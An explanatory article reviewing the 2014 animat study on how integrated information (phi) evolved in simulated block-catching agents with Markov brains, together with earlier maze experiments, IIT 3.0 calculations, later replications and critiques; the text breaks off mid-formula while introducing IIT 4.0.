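# The 2014 animat study: how integrated information evolved in simulated agents

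## What are animats, and what does integrated information measure?

In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (2014), Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues evolved small simulated agents that had to catch or avoid falling blocks, and tested whether the agents' networks became more integrated as they adapted. On average they did, and the increase was larger when the task demanded more memory. The team included Giulio Tononi, the psychiatrist who developed integrated information theory (IIT); his colleague Larissa Albantakis; the neuroscientist Christof Koch; and Arend Hintze and Christoph Adami, who study evolution using computer simulations.

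The study tracked integrated information, or phi, a quantity from integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness. Phi is a property of a network's wiring and logic, so anyone can calculate it for a small enough network without believing the theory.

### Animats and Markov brains

An animat is a simulated agent with sensors, motors and a small network connecting them that serves as its brain. Its body is a position in a grid world. A program switches the sensors on or off according to what is near that position, and uses the motors' states to determine where the animat moves next. The network elements that are neither sensors nor motors are called hidden elements, and they matter most here because they can hold memory.

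The animats in these studies have a kind of network called a Markov brain. *Markov Brains* (Hintze, Edlund and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a list of elements plus a set of logic gates that update the list. At each time step, all gates work in parallel, each reading the current values of a few elements, applying its own table of inputs and outputs, and writing the result to a few elements. The table can be that of a familiar gate such as AND or one with no name, and it can be deterministic or probabilistic. If one gate writes to a hidden element and another reads it a step later, an old sensor reading can still affect what the animat does now. A Markov brain is sparsely connected and each gate has its own function, whereas the nodes in an ordinary layered neural network typically all perform the same kind of function and connect to every node of the next layer.

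An animat's wiring evolves through changes to its genome, a list of up to 20,000 numbers. A certain pair of numbers (42 followed by 213, for one type of gate) marks the start of a gene. The numbers after it specify how many inputs and outputs the gate has, which elements they connect to, and what the gate's table contains. Animats that do well at the task leave more copies of their genomes, and copying introduces errors that change single numbers or delete or duplicate whole stretches. In the phi experiments, animats don't learn during their lives, so all improvement happens between generations. Selection depends only on performance, so any rise in phi is a side effect.

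### What IIT claims

The 2014 study used IIT 3.0, the version of integrated information theory that Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) had published seven months earlier in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*. They begin with experience and list five features of it that they take to be self-evident: an experience exists, has structure, differs from other possible experiences, forms a unity, and has definite borders. They match each feature to a requirement on the physical system that has the experience. For example, because experience is unified, the system must lose something when divided. They call these requirements postulates and describe them as unproven assumptions. The measure has since changed in Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*.

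From there, they identify an experience with the irreducible causal structure that a system has over itself, and the amount of consciousness with that structure's phi. One attraction of this idea is that it offers a reason why the cerebellum seems to contribute nothing to consciousness, despite having more neurons than the cerebral cortex. Its small modules work largely independently of one another. The animat experiments do not test this claim. The measurements in the 2014 study do not depend on whether IIT is correct, but Albantakis and colleagues point out that their suggestions about how consciousness evolved hold only to the extent that it is.

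### From small phi to big phi

The calculation starts with single mechanisms. A mechanism is one element, or several taken together, in its current state. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate it with three logic gates, A, B and C, that feed into one another. A and C are on and B is off, so the state of ABC is 101. C is an XOR gate, which turns on if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, was on a step earlier. If we ignore C's state, the four possible past states of A and B (00, 01, 10 and 11) are equally likely. Because C is on, only 01 and 10 remain possible. C also sends its output to A and B, so its state narrows down their possible future states too. Each mechanism therefore has two probability distributions, one over past states and one over future states. To get them, the experimenter puts the network into every possible state, including states that the animat may never reach, and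 records what follows.

The next step is to cut the mechanism, by replacing a connection with random noise, and measure how much of the constraint is lost. There are usually several places to cut, and small phi (φ) is the loss from the cut that does the least harm. If even this cut weakens the constraint, the mechanism does something that its parts do not do separately.

IIT 3.0 measures the loss as the earth mover's distance between two probability distributions. Each distribution is treated as a set of piles of earth, one pile per state, and the distance is the least work needed to reshape one set into the other. The work for each move is the amount of probability moved times the number of elements in which the two states differ. Moving a probability of 0.25 from state 110 to state 001, which differ in all three elements, takes 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 units of work. Moving the same 0.25 from 110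 to 100, which differ in one element, takes 0.25.

For C alone, noise on either input makes the XOR gate's output random, so C = 1 no longer rules out any past state of A and B. Turning the intact distribution (half on 10, half on 01) into the uniform one requires moving a probability of 0.25 from each of those two states by one step, which gives a loss of 0.5 on the past side.

The pair AB, which is in state 10, shows the rest of the procedure:

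- On the future side, A = 1 and B = 0 together guarantee that C will be on at the next step. With noise in place of one of them, C comes on only half the time. A probability of 0.5 moves by one element, so the effect value is 0.5.
- On the past side, the least harmful cut shifts a probability of 0.33 between the states 010 and 000. These also differ in one element, so the cause value is 0.33.

Small phi is the smaller of the two:

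$$\varphi(AB)=\min(0.33,\ 0.5)=0.33$$

Oizumi and colleagues take the minimum because a mechanism must have both causes and effects within the system. An element that receives signals from the system and sends none back may be informative to an outside observer, but it makes no difference to the system.

The effect value of 0.5 is for AB's effect on C alone. Over all three elements it is 0.25, which would have reduced small phi to 0.25. IIT 3.0 uses 0.5 because, for each mechanism, it counts only the one set of inputs and the one set of outputs for which the loss is greatest. The procedure therefore minimises over cuts first, then maximises over inputs and outputs.

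Three elements give seven possible mechanisms: three singles, three pairs and the full triple. In this system, small phi is above zero for four of them (A, B, C and AB), and these are the system's concepts. A concept in this technical sense is a piece of irreducible cause and effect, and need not stand for anything in the outside world. The pairs AC and BC and the triple ABC add nothing to what their parts already do.

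Big phi (Φ) applies the same procedure to the whole collection of concepts instead of a single pair of distributions. A cut now puts noise on all the connections from one part of the system to the other, in one direction only. The least harmful cut of ABC leaves the concepts A and B intact and destroys C and AB. The earth mover's distance again measures the loss, but the quantity moved is now small phi. The small phi of each destroyed concept moves to a "null" concept, which constrains nothing. The distance it moves is larger for concepts that constrained the system's past and future more sharply. For ABC in state 101, the total is Φ = 0.92.

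A brain usually contains many overlapping sets of elements with some big phi. The set with the highest value is the main complex, and IIT 3.0 excludes every set that overlaps it. Albantakis and colleagues place their three gates, A, B and C, inside a hypothetical animat brain with a fourth hidden element, D. ABCD also has a big phi above zero, but ABC has a higher one, so ABC is the main complex and D is outside it. This brain has six concepts across all its elements and four within the main complex. Both counts are useful because parts of a brain that are not integrated with the rest can still have concepts and help the animat.

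### Networks that score zero

Because the cut is one-way, big phi is zero for any system whose signals run only forwards, from sensors through intermediate elements to motors. The least harmful cut puts noise on the connections from later elements back to earlier ones, and nothing is lost because there are no such connections. This is true however long the chain is and however sophisticated its output. Oizumi and colleagues compare the situation to a company's board. An employee who transcribes recordings of the board's meetings is affected by the board, but he is not an integral part of it if he cannot give it feedback.

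Oizumi and colleagues' smallest examples are two light detectors with two elements each. In the first, the detecting element only drives an output element, and big phi is zero. In the second, the other element feeds back to the detecting element and makes it more sensitive at the next step. This detector has two concepts and a big phi of 1, and Oizumi and colleagues accept the implication that it is minimally conscious.

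A single element that feeds back on itself also scores zero, but because it has no parts to cut apart. It can still remember one bit for as long as its own signal keeps it in the same state, and an animat can use that bit. Memory therefore does not require any big phi, and it takes an experiment to find out whether animats that need memory will evolve integrated memory.

### Why only tiny networks

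Phi can be calculated exactly only for very small systems, because the search for the weakest point grows extremely fast as elements are added. The measure of phi used before IIT 3.0 required comparing every way of dividing a network into parts. In *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats*, Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011) report that there are 5 ways to divide three elements, 115,975 ways to divide ten, and about 4.8 × 10<sup>457</sup> ways to divide the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*. They calculated phi exactly for networks of up to 18 elements.

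When IIT 3.0 divides a system, it considers only one-way cuts between two parts, which reduces the number of cuts to check. But the search must be repeated for every candidate set of elements, for every mechanism and every choice of inputs and outputs within each set, and for each state the network enters. A 302-element network has roughly 10<sup>91</sup> subsets before any cuts are considered. Animats appeal to IIT's proponents largely because they are among the few things that both behave and have a phi that can be computed in practice.

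### The maze experiments

Two earlier studies had tracked phi as animats evolved to navigate a maze. Edlund and colleagues gave their animats 12 binary elements: six sensors, four internal elements and two motors. The maze was a series of walls, each with one door at a random position. While an animat stood in a doorway, a sensor showed whether the next door lay to the right. The signal vanished when the animat stepped out, so to navigate well it had to store one bit until it reached the next wall. The researchers ran evolution 64 times, with 300 animats per generation for 50,000 generations, and replaced the maze every 100 generations so that no lineage could adapt to just one layout.

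Their phi was the older measure. For a division P of the network X into parts, they computed

$$EI(P)=\sum_i H\big(P^{(i)}_t \mid P^{(i)}_{t+1}\big)-H\big(X_t \mid X_{t+1}\big)$$

where H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits about a state at time t given the state one step later. The formula expresses how much better the present state of the whole network pins down its past than the present states of the parts do separately. Phi is the value of EI at the weakest division (after a correction, without which the weakest division would nearly always be one element against all the rest), and the main complex is again the subset with the highest phi. Adami (2011), in *The Use of Information Theory in Evolutionary Biology*, explains why the search over divisions is worth its expense: treating every element as its own part can count the same integration twice when a group of elements acts as a unit.

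At the end of the 64 runs, the rank correlation between phi and fitness was 0.937, where 1 would mean that ordering the runs by phi gives the same order as ordering them by fitness. Fitness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with predictive information, a simpler measure of how well current sensor readings predict the next motor action. The best animat achieved 88% of the maximum score, compared with 93% for a hand-written controller.

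I would be wary of reading the 0.937 as a link between phi and memory in particular, and the paper itself supplies the reasons.

The runs fell into two groups, one above 70% of the maximum score and one below about 60%. Every run in the upper group used the door signal and only one in the lower group did, so some of the correlation may reflect the split between the groups. The main complex usually consisted of sensors and motors, and only occasionally included the element that stored the bit.

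Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, repeated the maze experiment with 126 new runs of 60,000 generations each. The correlation across runs was 0.79, down from 0.94 in the earlier experiment. Correlations within individual runs varied widely and averaged 0.69.

When Joshi and colleagues plotted phi against fitness, they found a sharp minimum level of phi at each level of fitness, and this minimum rose with fitness. Above it, animats with equal fitness could have very different amounts of phi. They concluded that a given level of performance requires some complexity and that any surplus is optional. This would also explain why the correlations between phi and fitness were unstable, since they are high only when most animats happen to be near the minimum. The animats faced no penalty for surplus complexity, whereas a real brain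 needs energy to maintain its neurons. The minimum also rose with fitness for the three other measures they tried, none of which involves searching for a weakest division.

After 45,000 generations of normal evolution, the best animats reached a fitness of 91% and phi went as high as 1.57 bits. Joshi and colleagues then removed selection by letting animats reproduce at random. Within 1,000 generations, the highest fitness was 0.03%, with a phi of 0.12 bits. Selection for performance evidently maintains phi in this maze, although random mutation would destroy any useful wiring, integrated or not.

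Both studies used a single type of environment, in which every animat needed the same one bit of memory. They could show that phi rises as animats get better at the maze, but not whether a task that demands more memory produces more phi. Their measure was also a single average over the states the animats visited and did not cover individual concepts. In 2014, Albantakis and colleagues instead used four block-catching tasks with different memory demands and applied the full IIT 3.0 framework.

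## How was the 2014 experiment run, and what did it find?

### The block-catching world

Albantakis and colleagues placed each animat on the bottom row of a grid 16 units wide and 36 high. The left and right edges connect, so a block that leaves on one side comes back on the other. In each trial, one block starts at the top and moves one unit down and one unit sideways per time step, always in the same direction. The animat is 3 units wide. It catches the block if any part of the two overlaps when the block reaches the bottom, and otherwise avoids it. The block's width determines whether the animat should catch or avoid it.

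An animat's brain has at most eight elements: two sensors, four hidden elements and two motors. The sensors sit at the two ends of the animat's body, with a blind spot one unit wide between them. A sensor is on whenever part of the block is directly above it, at any height. If only one motor is on, the animat moves one unit to the left or right. If both motors are on, or both are off, it stays still.

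The program resets the sensors and motors at every step, so no signal can travel from the brain back into a sensor, or from a motor back into the brain. Therefore, only hidden elements can belong to the main complex or form concepts. The four hidden elements can form at most 15 concepts.

An animat's fitness is the share of 128 trials it gets right. The trials cover all 16 starting positions, both directions of movement and up to four block widths. In tasks with only two widths, each trial runs twice. An animat that never moved would get between 44% and 50% of the trials right, depending on the task, because some blocks would land on it and others would miss.

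Each evolutionary run began with 100 animats whose brains had no connections at all. Earlier animat studies had given evolution a head start. Starting from nothing takes more generations, but it keeps accidental connections out of the results. To fill each new generation, the program drew 100 parents at random, with a chance proportional to

$$S = 1.02^{\,\text{number of correct trials}}$$

Each additional correct trial raised an animat's chance of reproducing by 2%, so an animat that got every trial right was about 3.6 times as likely to reproduce as one that got half of them right. Each number in a copied genome had a 0.5% chance of changing. Each copied genome also had a 2% chance of losing a stretch of 16 to 512 numbers and a 5% chance of having a stretch of that length duplicated.

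After 60,000 generations, the researchers picked one animat and traced its line of descent back to the start. The choice of animat hardly matters, because the ancestries of all 100 soon merge when followed backwards. They did 50 runs for each task, which gave 50 independent lines per task. Every 512 generations along each line, they calculated phi and the other IIT 3.0 measures for every state that the brain entered during its trials, then averaged the results, weighting each state by how often it occurred.

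### Why the four tasks need different amounts of memory

As a block 1 unit wide passes from left to right over a stationary animat, it turns on the left sensor for one step, spends the next step over the blind spot, and then turns on the right sensor for one step. A block 2 units wide turns on the left sensor for two steps and then the right sensor for two. Only a block at least 3 units wide can span the blind spot and turn on both sensors at once. It does so for one step if it is 3 units wide, two steps if it is 4, three if it is 5, and four if it is 6.

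The tasks use these differences:

- **Task 1: catch width 1, avoid width 3.** If both sensors are on, the block must be 3 units wide, so a single moment can settle its width. The animat still needs memory to work out which way the block is moving, because that takes at least two successive readings.
- **Task 2: catch width 1, avoid width 2.** Neither block can turn on both sensors, so the animat needs memory for width as well as direction.
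- **Task 3: catch widths 1 and 4, avoid widths 2 and 3.** If both sensors are on, the block is 3 or 4 units wide, but the animat should avoid one of these and catch the other. Remembering one earlier step is enough to decide, as in Task 2. An animat that simply catches width 1 and avoids everything else already scores 75%.
- **Task 4: catch widths 3 and 6, avoid widths 4 and 5.** Every block turns on both sensors at some point, so that signal alone says nothing about what to do. The animat has to combine at least three time steps.

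Albantakis and colleagues therefore predicted that integration would be lowest in Task 1, intermediate in Tasks 2 and 3, and highest in Task 4. They reasoned that four hidden elements can combine inputs from only a few time steps unless they feed back to one another. They were more cautious about predicting how hard it would be for animats to evolve to solve each task, since an animat can change what it senses by moving.

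### Results by task

| Task | Mean final fitness | Lines with perfect final fitness | Mean correlation of fitness with big phi | Mean correlation of fitness with number of concepts | Lines where integration rose significantly with fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.2% | 13 of 50 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 12 of 50 |
| 2 | 94.0% | 22 of 50 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 24 of 50 |
| 3 | 82.9% | 0 of 50 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 24 of 50 |
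| 4 | 79.5% | 0 of 50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 33 of 50 |

These are rank correlations along each line of descent, averaged over the 50 lines. Even the Task 4 correlation is lower than the within-run average of 0.69 from the maze experiments, although that figure is for an older version of phi.

The correlation between fitness and phi rises from Task 1 to Task 4, as predicted. In every task, the number of concepts correlates more strongly with fitness than phi does because it includes concepts outside the main complex.

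Tasks 1 and 2 are the most useful pair for separating the effects of memory from those of difficulty. Animats reached the same average fitness in both, yet those in Task 2 ended up with more concepts (p < 0.001) and higher phi (p = 0.019). Task 4 needs the most memory but was also the hardest, so its results are harder to attribute to memory alone.

The lines varied a lot. Integration rose significantly with fitness in only about a quarter of them in Task 1, and even in Task 4 it did not in 17 of 50. The counts in the last column are probably too high, because the animats along one line are related and so aren't independent observations. In one Task 1 line, the brain became integrated as fitness first rose, then lost its integration around generation 13,800, and fitness jumped again.

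### How strong are the differences between tasks?

The team also compared the levels each measure had reached by the last 3,000 generations. Across all 50 lines of each task, the number of concepts (p = 0.001), their summed small phi (p = 0.002) and big phi (p = 0.016) differed significantly between tasks, and animats in the tasks that needed more memory had higher phi. The number of elements in the main complex and the number of concepts within it did not differ significantly.

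Phi was higher in Tasks 2, 3 and 4 than in Task 1 (p = 0.019, 0.011 and 0.004, respectively). After a strict correction for the six possible pairs of tasks, only the difference between Tasks 1 and 4 would remain significant.

Fitness was much lower in Tasks 3 and 4, so Albantakis and colleagues also compared the tasks at equal fitness. They kept only the 9 fittest lines of Task 3 and the 7 fittest of Task 4, whose average fitness was closest to that of all 50 lines in Task 1. With these selected lines, the contrasts between tasks were stronger. All five measures now differed, including the size of the main complex, and phi was higher in the Task 4 group than in any other task.

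Matching on fitness is reasonable, since an animat that has barely learned a task is poor evidence of what solving it requires. But it compares the best few lines of a hard task with all the lines of an easy one, and a score of 94% is harder to reach in Task 4 than in Task 1. Selecting the fittest lines of Task 1 as well would probably not have removed the difference in phi, because more than half of the perfect animats in that task had a phi of zero. The small samples are a harder problem to resolve. For example, the comparison between Tasks 3 and 4 was between 9 lines and 7.

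### Which brains solved the tasks?

The evolved wiring is more direct evidence of whether a task requires integration. The table shows the highest fitness any animat reached with each kind of brain.

| Task | One hidden element | Two hidden elements | Any modular brain | Any brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 78.1% | 96.9% | 96.1% | 100% (briefly, in one line) |
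| 4 | 77.3% | 93.8% | 89.8% | 97.7% |

In Task 1, 7 of the 13 perfect animats had modular brains. All seven had evolved the same wiring, with two hidden elements that each feed back on themselves but not on each other, which provides memory without any phi. The other six had feedback between hidden elements and therefore a main complex. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) compares one brain of each kind and describes them as very similar in what they do, although one is integrated and the other is "a cascade of switches". The integrated brain's main complex has only two elements and so at most three concepts.

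In one of the six integrated lines, the animats stayed at 87.5% fitness for more than 40,000 generations, with a single concept and no integration. A main complex then appeared at generation 51,712, and fitness had reached 100% by the next measurement, 512 generations later.

In Task 2, 6 of the 22 perfect animats were modular and 16 were integrated. Five of the modular brains had the same wiring as the modular brains in Task 1. Eight of the integrated brains used two hidden elements and eight used three. The larger share of integrated brains in Task 2 (16 of 22, compared with 6 of 13 in Task 1) fits the idea that memory favours integration, but a difference of this size could be due to chance.

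Task 3 is a weaker case for integration than its middle ranking might suggest. A modular brain got 96.1% of the trials right, five trials short of perfect. The one animat that reached 100% had four hidden elements, but only two of them formed a main complex. It had very many concepts overall, but its integration was about the same as that of the integrated animats with perfect scores in Tasks 1 and 2.

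Modular brains fell furthest behind in Task 4. None scored above 89.8%, while the best animat got 125 of 128 trials right, or 97.7%. All eight lines with fitness above 90% had integrated brains. This would be weaker evidence that integration and fitness are linked if almost every brain in Task 4 was integrated regardless of how well it performed. When Olesen, Waade and colleagues reran the task in *Phi fluctuates with surprisal* (2023), 94 of their 100 lines ended with some integration. Albantakis and colleagues also note that a modular brain with four hidden elements might in principle solve Task 4, although none that could do so evolved.

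The best Task 4 animat had three hidden elements and an average phi of 1.13, compared with 0.10 for the paper's example of an integrated Task 1 animat. All three elements belonged to the main complex in some states, but only two did in others.

Although its concepts are defined entirely inside the brain, they can also correspond to behaviour. While the animat follows a block to the right, A and C are on and B is off. The pair AC forms a concept. When both elements are on, the hidden elements will be in the same state at the next step, and that state occurs together with the right motor being on. An observer could read this concept as "keep going right". When the animat follows a block to the left, the pair AB forms the corresponding concept.

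### Taking away a sensor or a motor

The four tasks differ in both their blocks and their memory demands. To change the need for memory without changing the blocks, the researchers evolved three more sets of 50 lines in Task 1, each with a different handicap.

In the first set, one sensor was permanently off. The animat could no longer recognise a wide block from both sensors being on, so it had to judge width from a sequence of readings. Average fitness fell from 94.2% to 82.8%. All five measures of concepts and integration rose (p < 0.001 for each), to levels similar to those in Task 4. Integration increased significantly with fitness in 36 of 50 lines, compared with 12 of 50 when both sensors worked.

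This is the study's most convincing result, because the comparison uses all 50 lines on each side, the blocks are identical, and the size of the main complex increases along with the other measures. It doesn't show that integration is necessary, though, since one of the four lines that reached 98.4% fitness with one sensor had a modular brain.

Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, later tested whether one-sensor animats rely more on their hidden elements. They evolved new animats and traced the causes of each movement back through the brain for up to 15 time steps. Hidden elements made up a larger share of those causes in one-sensor animats than in two-sensor animats. Of the 50 one-sensor lines, the comparison included only the 11 with fitness above 80%.

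In the second set, one motor was permanently off, so the animat could only stand still or move in one direction. It could still use both sensors to recognise a wide block, but it had to plan its movements over several steps. Main complexes had more elements (p = 0.002) and phi was higher (p < 0.001) across all 50 lines. The total number of concepts was significantly higher only among the 10 fittest. Average fitness was 78.8% and no animat got above 87.5%, so the team could not compare these animats with ordinary Task 1 animats at equal fitness.

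In the third set, each sensor had a 1% chance of giving the wrong reading at each step. The researchers expected this to favour memory too, since an animat could use earlier readings to correct a false one. The animats adapted to the noise to some extent, scoring 79.0% when tested with it, against 76.3% for animats that had evolved without it. But on average they had no more concepts or integration.

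Albantakis and colleagues then looked at the 20 lines that coped best with the noise. These had more concepts than the ordinary Task 1 animats (p = 0.008), but the differences in summed small phi and in the size of the main complex were only trends (p between 0.08 and 0.11). They count this as support for their prediction, but the support is weak because it depends on a subset of lines and the full set showed no effect.

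### Two simpler measures

The team also tracked two quantities that do not involve cutting the network. Sensor-motor information is the amount of information the current sensor readings carry about the next motor states. Predictive information is the amount the current state of the whole brain carries about its next state. Edlund and colleagues had used the name "predictive information" for the first quantity.

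Neither sensor-motor information nor predictive information followed the memory demands of the tasks. In Tasks 1 and 2, sensor-motor information peaked early and then fell as the animats evolved more memory. In Task 1, the first useful connections ran straight from sensors to motors, and hidden elements later took over some of the control. Predictive information rose during evolution in every task and was highest in Task 4. However, it was the same in Tasks 1 and 2, and removing a sensor or a motor made little difference to it.

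Albantakis and colleagues conclude that predictive information mostly reflects how many hidden elements a brain has evolved. Phi did differ between Task 1 and Task 2, and between animats with one sensor and those with two. But a brain with more hidden elements can also form a larger main complex, so part of the rise in phi may also be due to the number of hidden elements.

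## Why did integrated brains do better, and has the finding been repeated?

Albantakis and colleagues attribute the success of integrated brains to their better use of limited space. An animat has at most four hidden elements, and everything it remembers or works out has to fit into them. Integrated brains use these elements better because combinations of elements can have functions of their own, which raises the number of possible concepts from 4 to 15 without adding elements or wiring. Feedback also lets the same few elements keep a sensor reading and combine it with later ones. Still, a brain can have many concepts with little integration, as the perfect Task 3 animat did.

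Albantakis and colleagues also concede that a modular brain could in principle solve any task if it had enough elements and time steps. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly proved that for every network with feedback, and any time horizon chosen in advance, there is a feed-forward network with zero phi and the same input-output behaviour. In one of their examples, a network of four noisy elements with feedback has a phi of 0.28 bits, and a feed-forward chain with zero phi produces statistically identical output two steps after an input.

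A brain without feedback usually needs more elements to do the same job. The simplest way to remove feedback is to add a new set of hidden elements for every time step. Over the 36 steps of a trial, a brain with four hidden elements would then need more than a hundred.

The advantage of integration therefore depends on elements being scarce. The 2014 experiment made them scarce by setting a fixed cap, with no penalty for using elements or connections. Real brains use energy on both, which could favour integrated brains because they need fewer neurons, or put them at a disadvantage if feedback takes more wiring. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

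### Many solutions to the same task

Albantakis and colleagues propose a further advantage, degeneracy, which means that many different structures can perform the same function. They collected every animat with a perfect score from all the lines of descent in Tasks 1 and 2 and counted the distinct versions.

| Distinct versions among perfect animats | Task 1, integrated | Task 1, modular | Task 2, integrated | Task 2, modular |
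|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour patterns | 332 | 44 | 407 | 85 |
| Complete sets of logic rules | 341 | 60 | 920 | 235 |
| Wiring diagrams | 15 | 11 | 34 | 30 |

Integrated brains varied much more than modular ones in their logic and behaviour, but only slightly more in their wiring. The Task 2 counts are hard to compare because 16 of the 22 lines that ended with a perfect score were integrated, so there were probably more integrated animats to count. Task 1 allows a fairer comparison, with six integrated lines and seven modular ones. In the last generation of that task, the six integrated animats all behaved differently from one another, even though five had the same wiring, while the seven modular animats showed only two types of behaviour.

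This variety could help because a population with many variants is more likely to include one that happens to suit a new problem. Evolution should also find integrated solutions more easily if there are more of them, but in Task 1 it arrived at modular and integrated solutions about equally often. Once a line had a perfect solution of one kind, its descendants rarely switched to the other.

Albantakis and Tononi (2015), in *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, tested whether integrated animats cope better with new problems. They took animats that had evolved perfect scores within 30,000 generations and made the task harder by adding blocks of other sizes. The rules for the new blocks were congruent with the old rules, neutral, or reversed. With congruent rules, integrated animats lost less fitness than modular ones, recovered faster, and were still fitter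 30,000 generations later.

The work is a one-paragraph conference abstract with no sample sizes or fitness values. It also gives no results for neutral or reversed rules. Reversed rules would be a harder test of flexibility, since congruent rules reward an animat for behaving as before. The integrated animats also had many concepts, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of integration from the effect of the number of functions a brain has.

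### Rewarding integration directly

In all these experiments, selection acted only on performance, so phi could be a by-product of success. Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2018), in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, tried rewarding integration itself. They evolved Markov brains in a similar block-catching task and multiplied each animat's usual fitness by a bonus:

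$$\omega = 1.1^{\alpha}\left(\frac{\kappa}{\kappa_{\max}}+1\right)$$

Here α is the number of blocks the animat handled correctly in 80 trials, and κ is its score on a measure of its brain or genome. An animat with the highest possible κ was twice as likely to reproduce as one with the same performance and a κ of zero, an advantage equal to about seven more correct trials. The researchers tested eight measures in turn, with 128 runs of 10,000 generations each.

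The bonus for integration was meant to preserve mutations that improve how a brain processes information but do not yet improve its performance. Such a mutation may have no effect on performance until another mutation makes use of it, and the population can lose it by chance in the meantime.

The measure of integration was an approximation called Φ<sub>atomic</sub>. It uses the formula from the maze experiments, but only for the division in which every element is its own part. It therefore needs much less computation than IIT 3.0's measure, but is also much less strict. Suppose a sensor switches on and off at random and another element copies it one step later. Neither element's present state gives any information about its own past state, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty in total. The present state of the pair shows the sensor's past state, which leaves 1 bit. Φ<sub>atomic</sub> is the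 difference, 1 bit, even though the pair has no feedback and its big phi is zero.

With the bonus for Φ<sub>atomic</sub>, animats improved faster and reached a higher average performance. A bonus for genome size worked even better. (Schossau and colleagues also tested bonuses for sparse and for dense wiring, but their results and conclusions contradict each other on which of these helped.)

The experiment is some evidence that integration is more than a by-product, because rewarding it changed how well the animats performed. But rewarding genome length helped more, even though a long genome processes no information and only provides room for more logic gates. Both rewards may work by preserving material that later mutations can use. If so, integration helps evolution to search but is not necessarily what makes the finished brain good at catching blocks. In a second task, producing random-looking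 sequences of bits, selection for Φ<sub>atomic</sub> alone had only a very small effect on performance.

### The 2023 replication

Olesen and colleagues repeated Task 1 (the "easy task") and Task 4 (the "hard task") for 60,000 generations. They based their study on the 2014 code and again used IIT 3.0. Albantakis worked on both studies, so the replication was not fully independent.

| | Easy task | Hard task |
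|---|---|---|
| Lines | 50 | 100 |
| Lines with perfect final fitness | 34 | 8 |
| Lines with a final phi of zero | 10 | 6 |
| Trials with an average phi of zero | 22% | 8.3% |
| Median phi | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Upper quartile of phi | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Highest phi | 2.49 | 4.11 |

Average phi was again higher in the hard task, and fewer animats had zero phi, but the gap between the tasks was much smaller than in 2014. Median phi was twice as high in the hard task, but the upper quartile, the value that the top quarter of measurements exceed, was higher in the easy one. Olesen and colleagues conclude that the hard task puts more pressure on animats to have some integration than to have a lot of it. This is weaker than the 2014 claim that more demanding tasks lead to more phi.

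The animats also performed much better than in 2014, when 13 of 50 lines ended with a perfect score in Task 1 and none of 50 did in Task 4. Olesen and colleagues attribute the improvement to a more efficient evolutionary algorithm in MABE, the software they used, and think the algorithm probably also explains why phi was more similar across the two tasks.

If so, the amount of integration that evolves depends partly on the search procedure. Modular solutions to the easy task seem to have become rarer, even though the task was the same and still did not require integration. Only 10 of the later study's 50 lines ended with a phi of zero, so at most 10 of the 34 perfect lines were modular, compared with 7 of 13 in 2014.

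The replication did not include Task 2 or the animats with one sensor, so it can't separate the effect of memory from that of difficulty.

The main aim was to relate phi to surprisal. Surprisal measures how unexpected an animat's sensor readings are, judged here by what perfect animats usually sense. Over evolution, surprisal fell as phi rose. Within a trial, the two tended to change at the same moments, especially when the block first came into view. They sometimes changed in the same direction and sometimes in opposite directions.

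### Animats in groups and on paths

If the scarcity explanation is right, animats with better sensors should need less integration. An experiment by Fischer, Mostaghim and Albantakis (2020), in *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats*, supports this. They evolved groups of identical animats that had to move back and forth between two rooms without bumping into one another. The standard animat had two sensors facing forward, one for walls and one for other animats. Animats with both types of sensor on three sides were fitter than the standard ones and coped better with most changes to the environment, yet most had a phi of zero.

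Taking sensors away also lowered phi, which seems to contradict the 2014 result for one-sensor animats. But without a separate sensor for other animats, these animats never became good at the task. A shortage of sensors can apparently raise phi only if the animats can still make up for it with memory.

Animats that evolved alone had an easier task because they had no other animats to bump into, and they had lower phi than animats from medium-sized groups or groups of random size. This fits the 2014 finding, but most of the other differences between group sizes were not significant. Each condition had only 30 runs, and phi varied widely within them.

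A more direct test of scarcity would be to give animats more hidden elements and see whether integration falls. Fischer and colleagues raised the number from four to eight and performance did not improve, but these brains were too big for them to calculate phi.

Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, evolved animats to follow a path on which symbols mark left and right turns. There were three conditions, with 50 runs each:

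- **Fixed symbols.** Each of two symbols always had the same meaning, so there was nothing to remember about them. All 50 final animats completed every path.
- **Two changing symbols.** The program reassigned the meanings in each trial, so an animat had to find out which symbol meant left and remember it. Of the 50 animats, 31 completed every path.
- **Four changing symbols.** Only 16 of the 50 animats completed every path.

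Some successful animats in every condition had modular brains and others had integrated ones, although most of the successful animats with fixed symbols were modular. Successful animats averaged 1.9 hidden elements with fixed symbols and 3.4 in each of the other conditions. Among the integrated brains, phi was highest with two changing symbols, not four.

The task with four symbols may have required less memory than intended. None of the 16 successful animats used both of the sensors needed to tell all four symbols apart, and two ignored the symbols altogether. Animats can often solve a task with less memory than it appears to need, so ranking tasks by their apparent memory demands is risky.

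In *Integrated Information and State Differentiation* (2016), Marshall, Gomez-Ramirez and Tononi also used evolved animats to test whether they could estimate phi from the number and variety of states a network can enter, which are much easier to calculate. The two measures rose together in networks of several sizes. However, the researchers had evolved these networks to be integrated, so the method works only if one already knows that a network is integrated.

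### Does the result depend on the version of phi?

Apart from Schossau and colleagues' approximation, all of these later animat experiments used IIT 3.0. IIT 4.0 measures the loss from a cut differently. In place of the earth mover's distance, it uses

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\max_x\; p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

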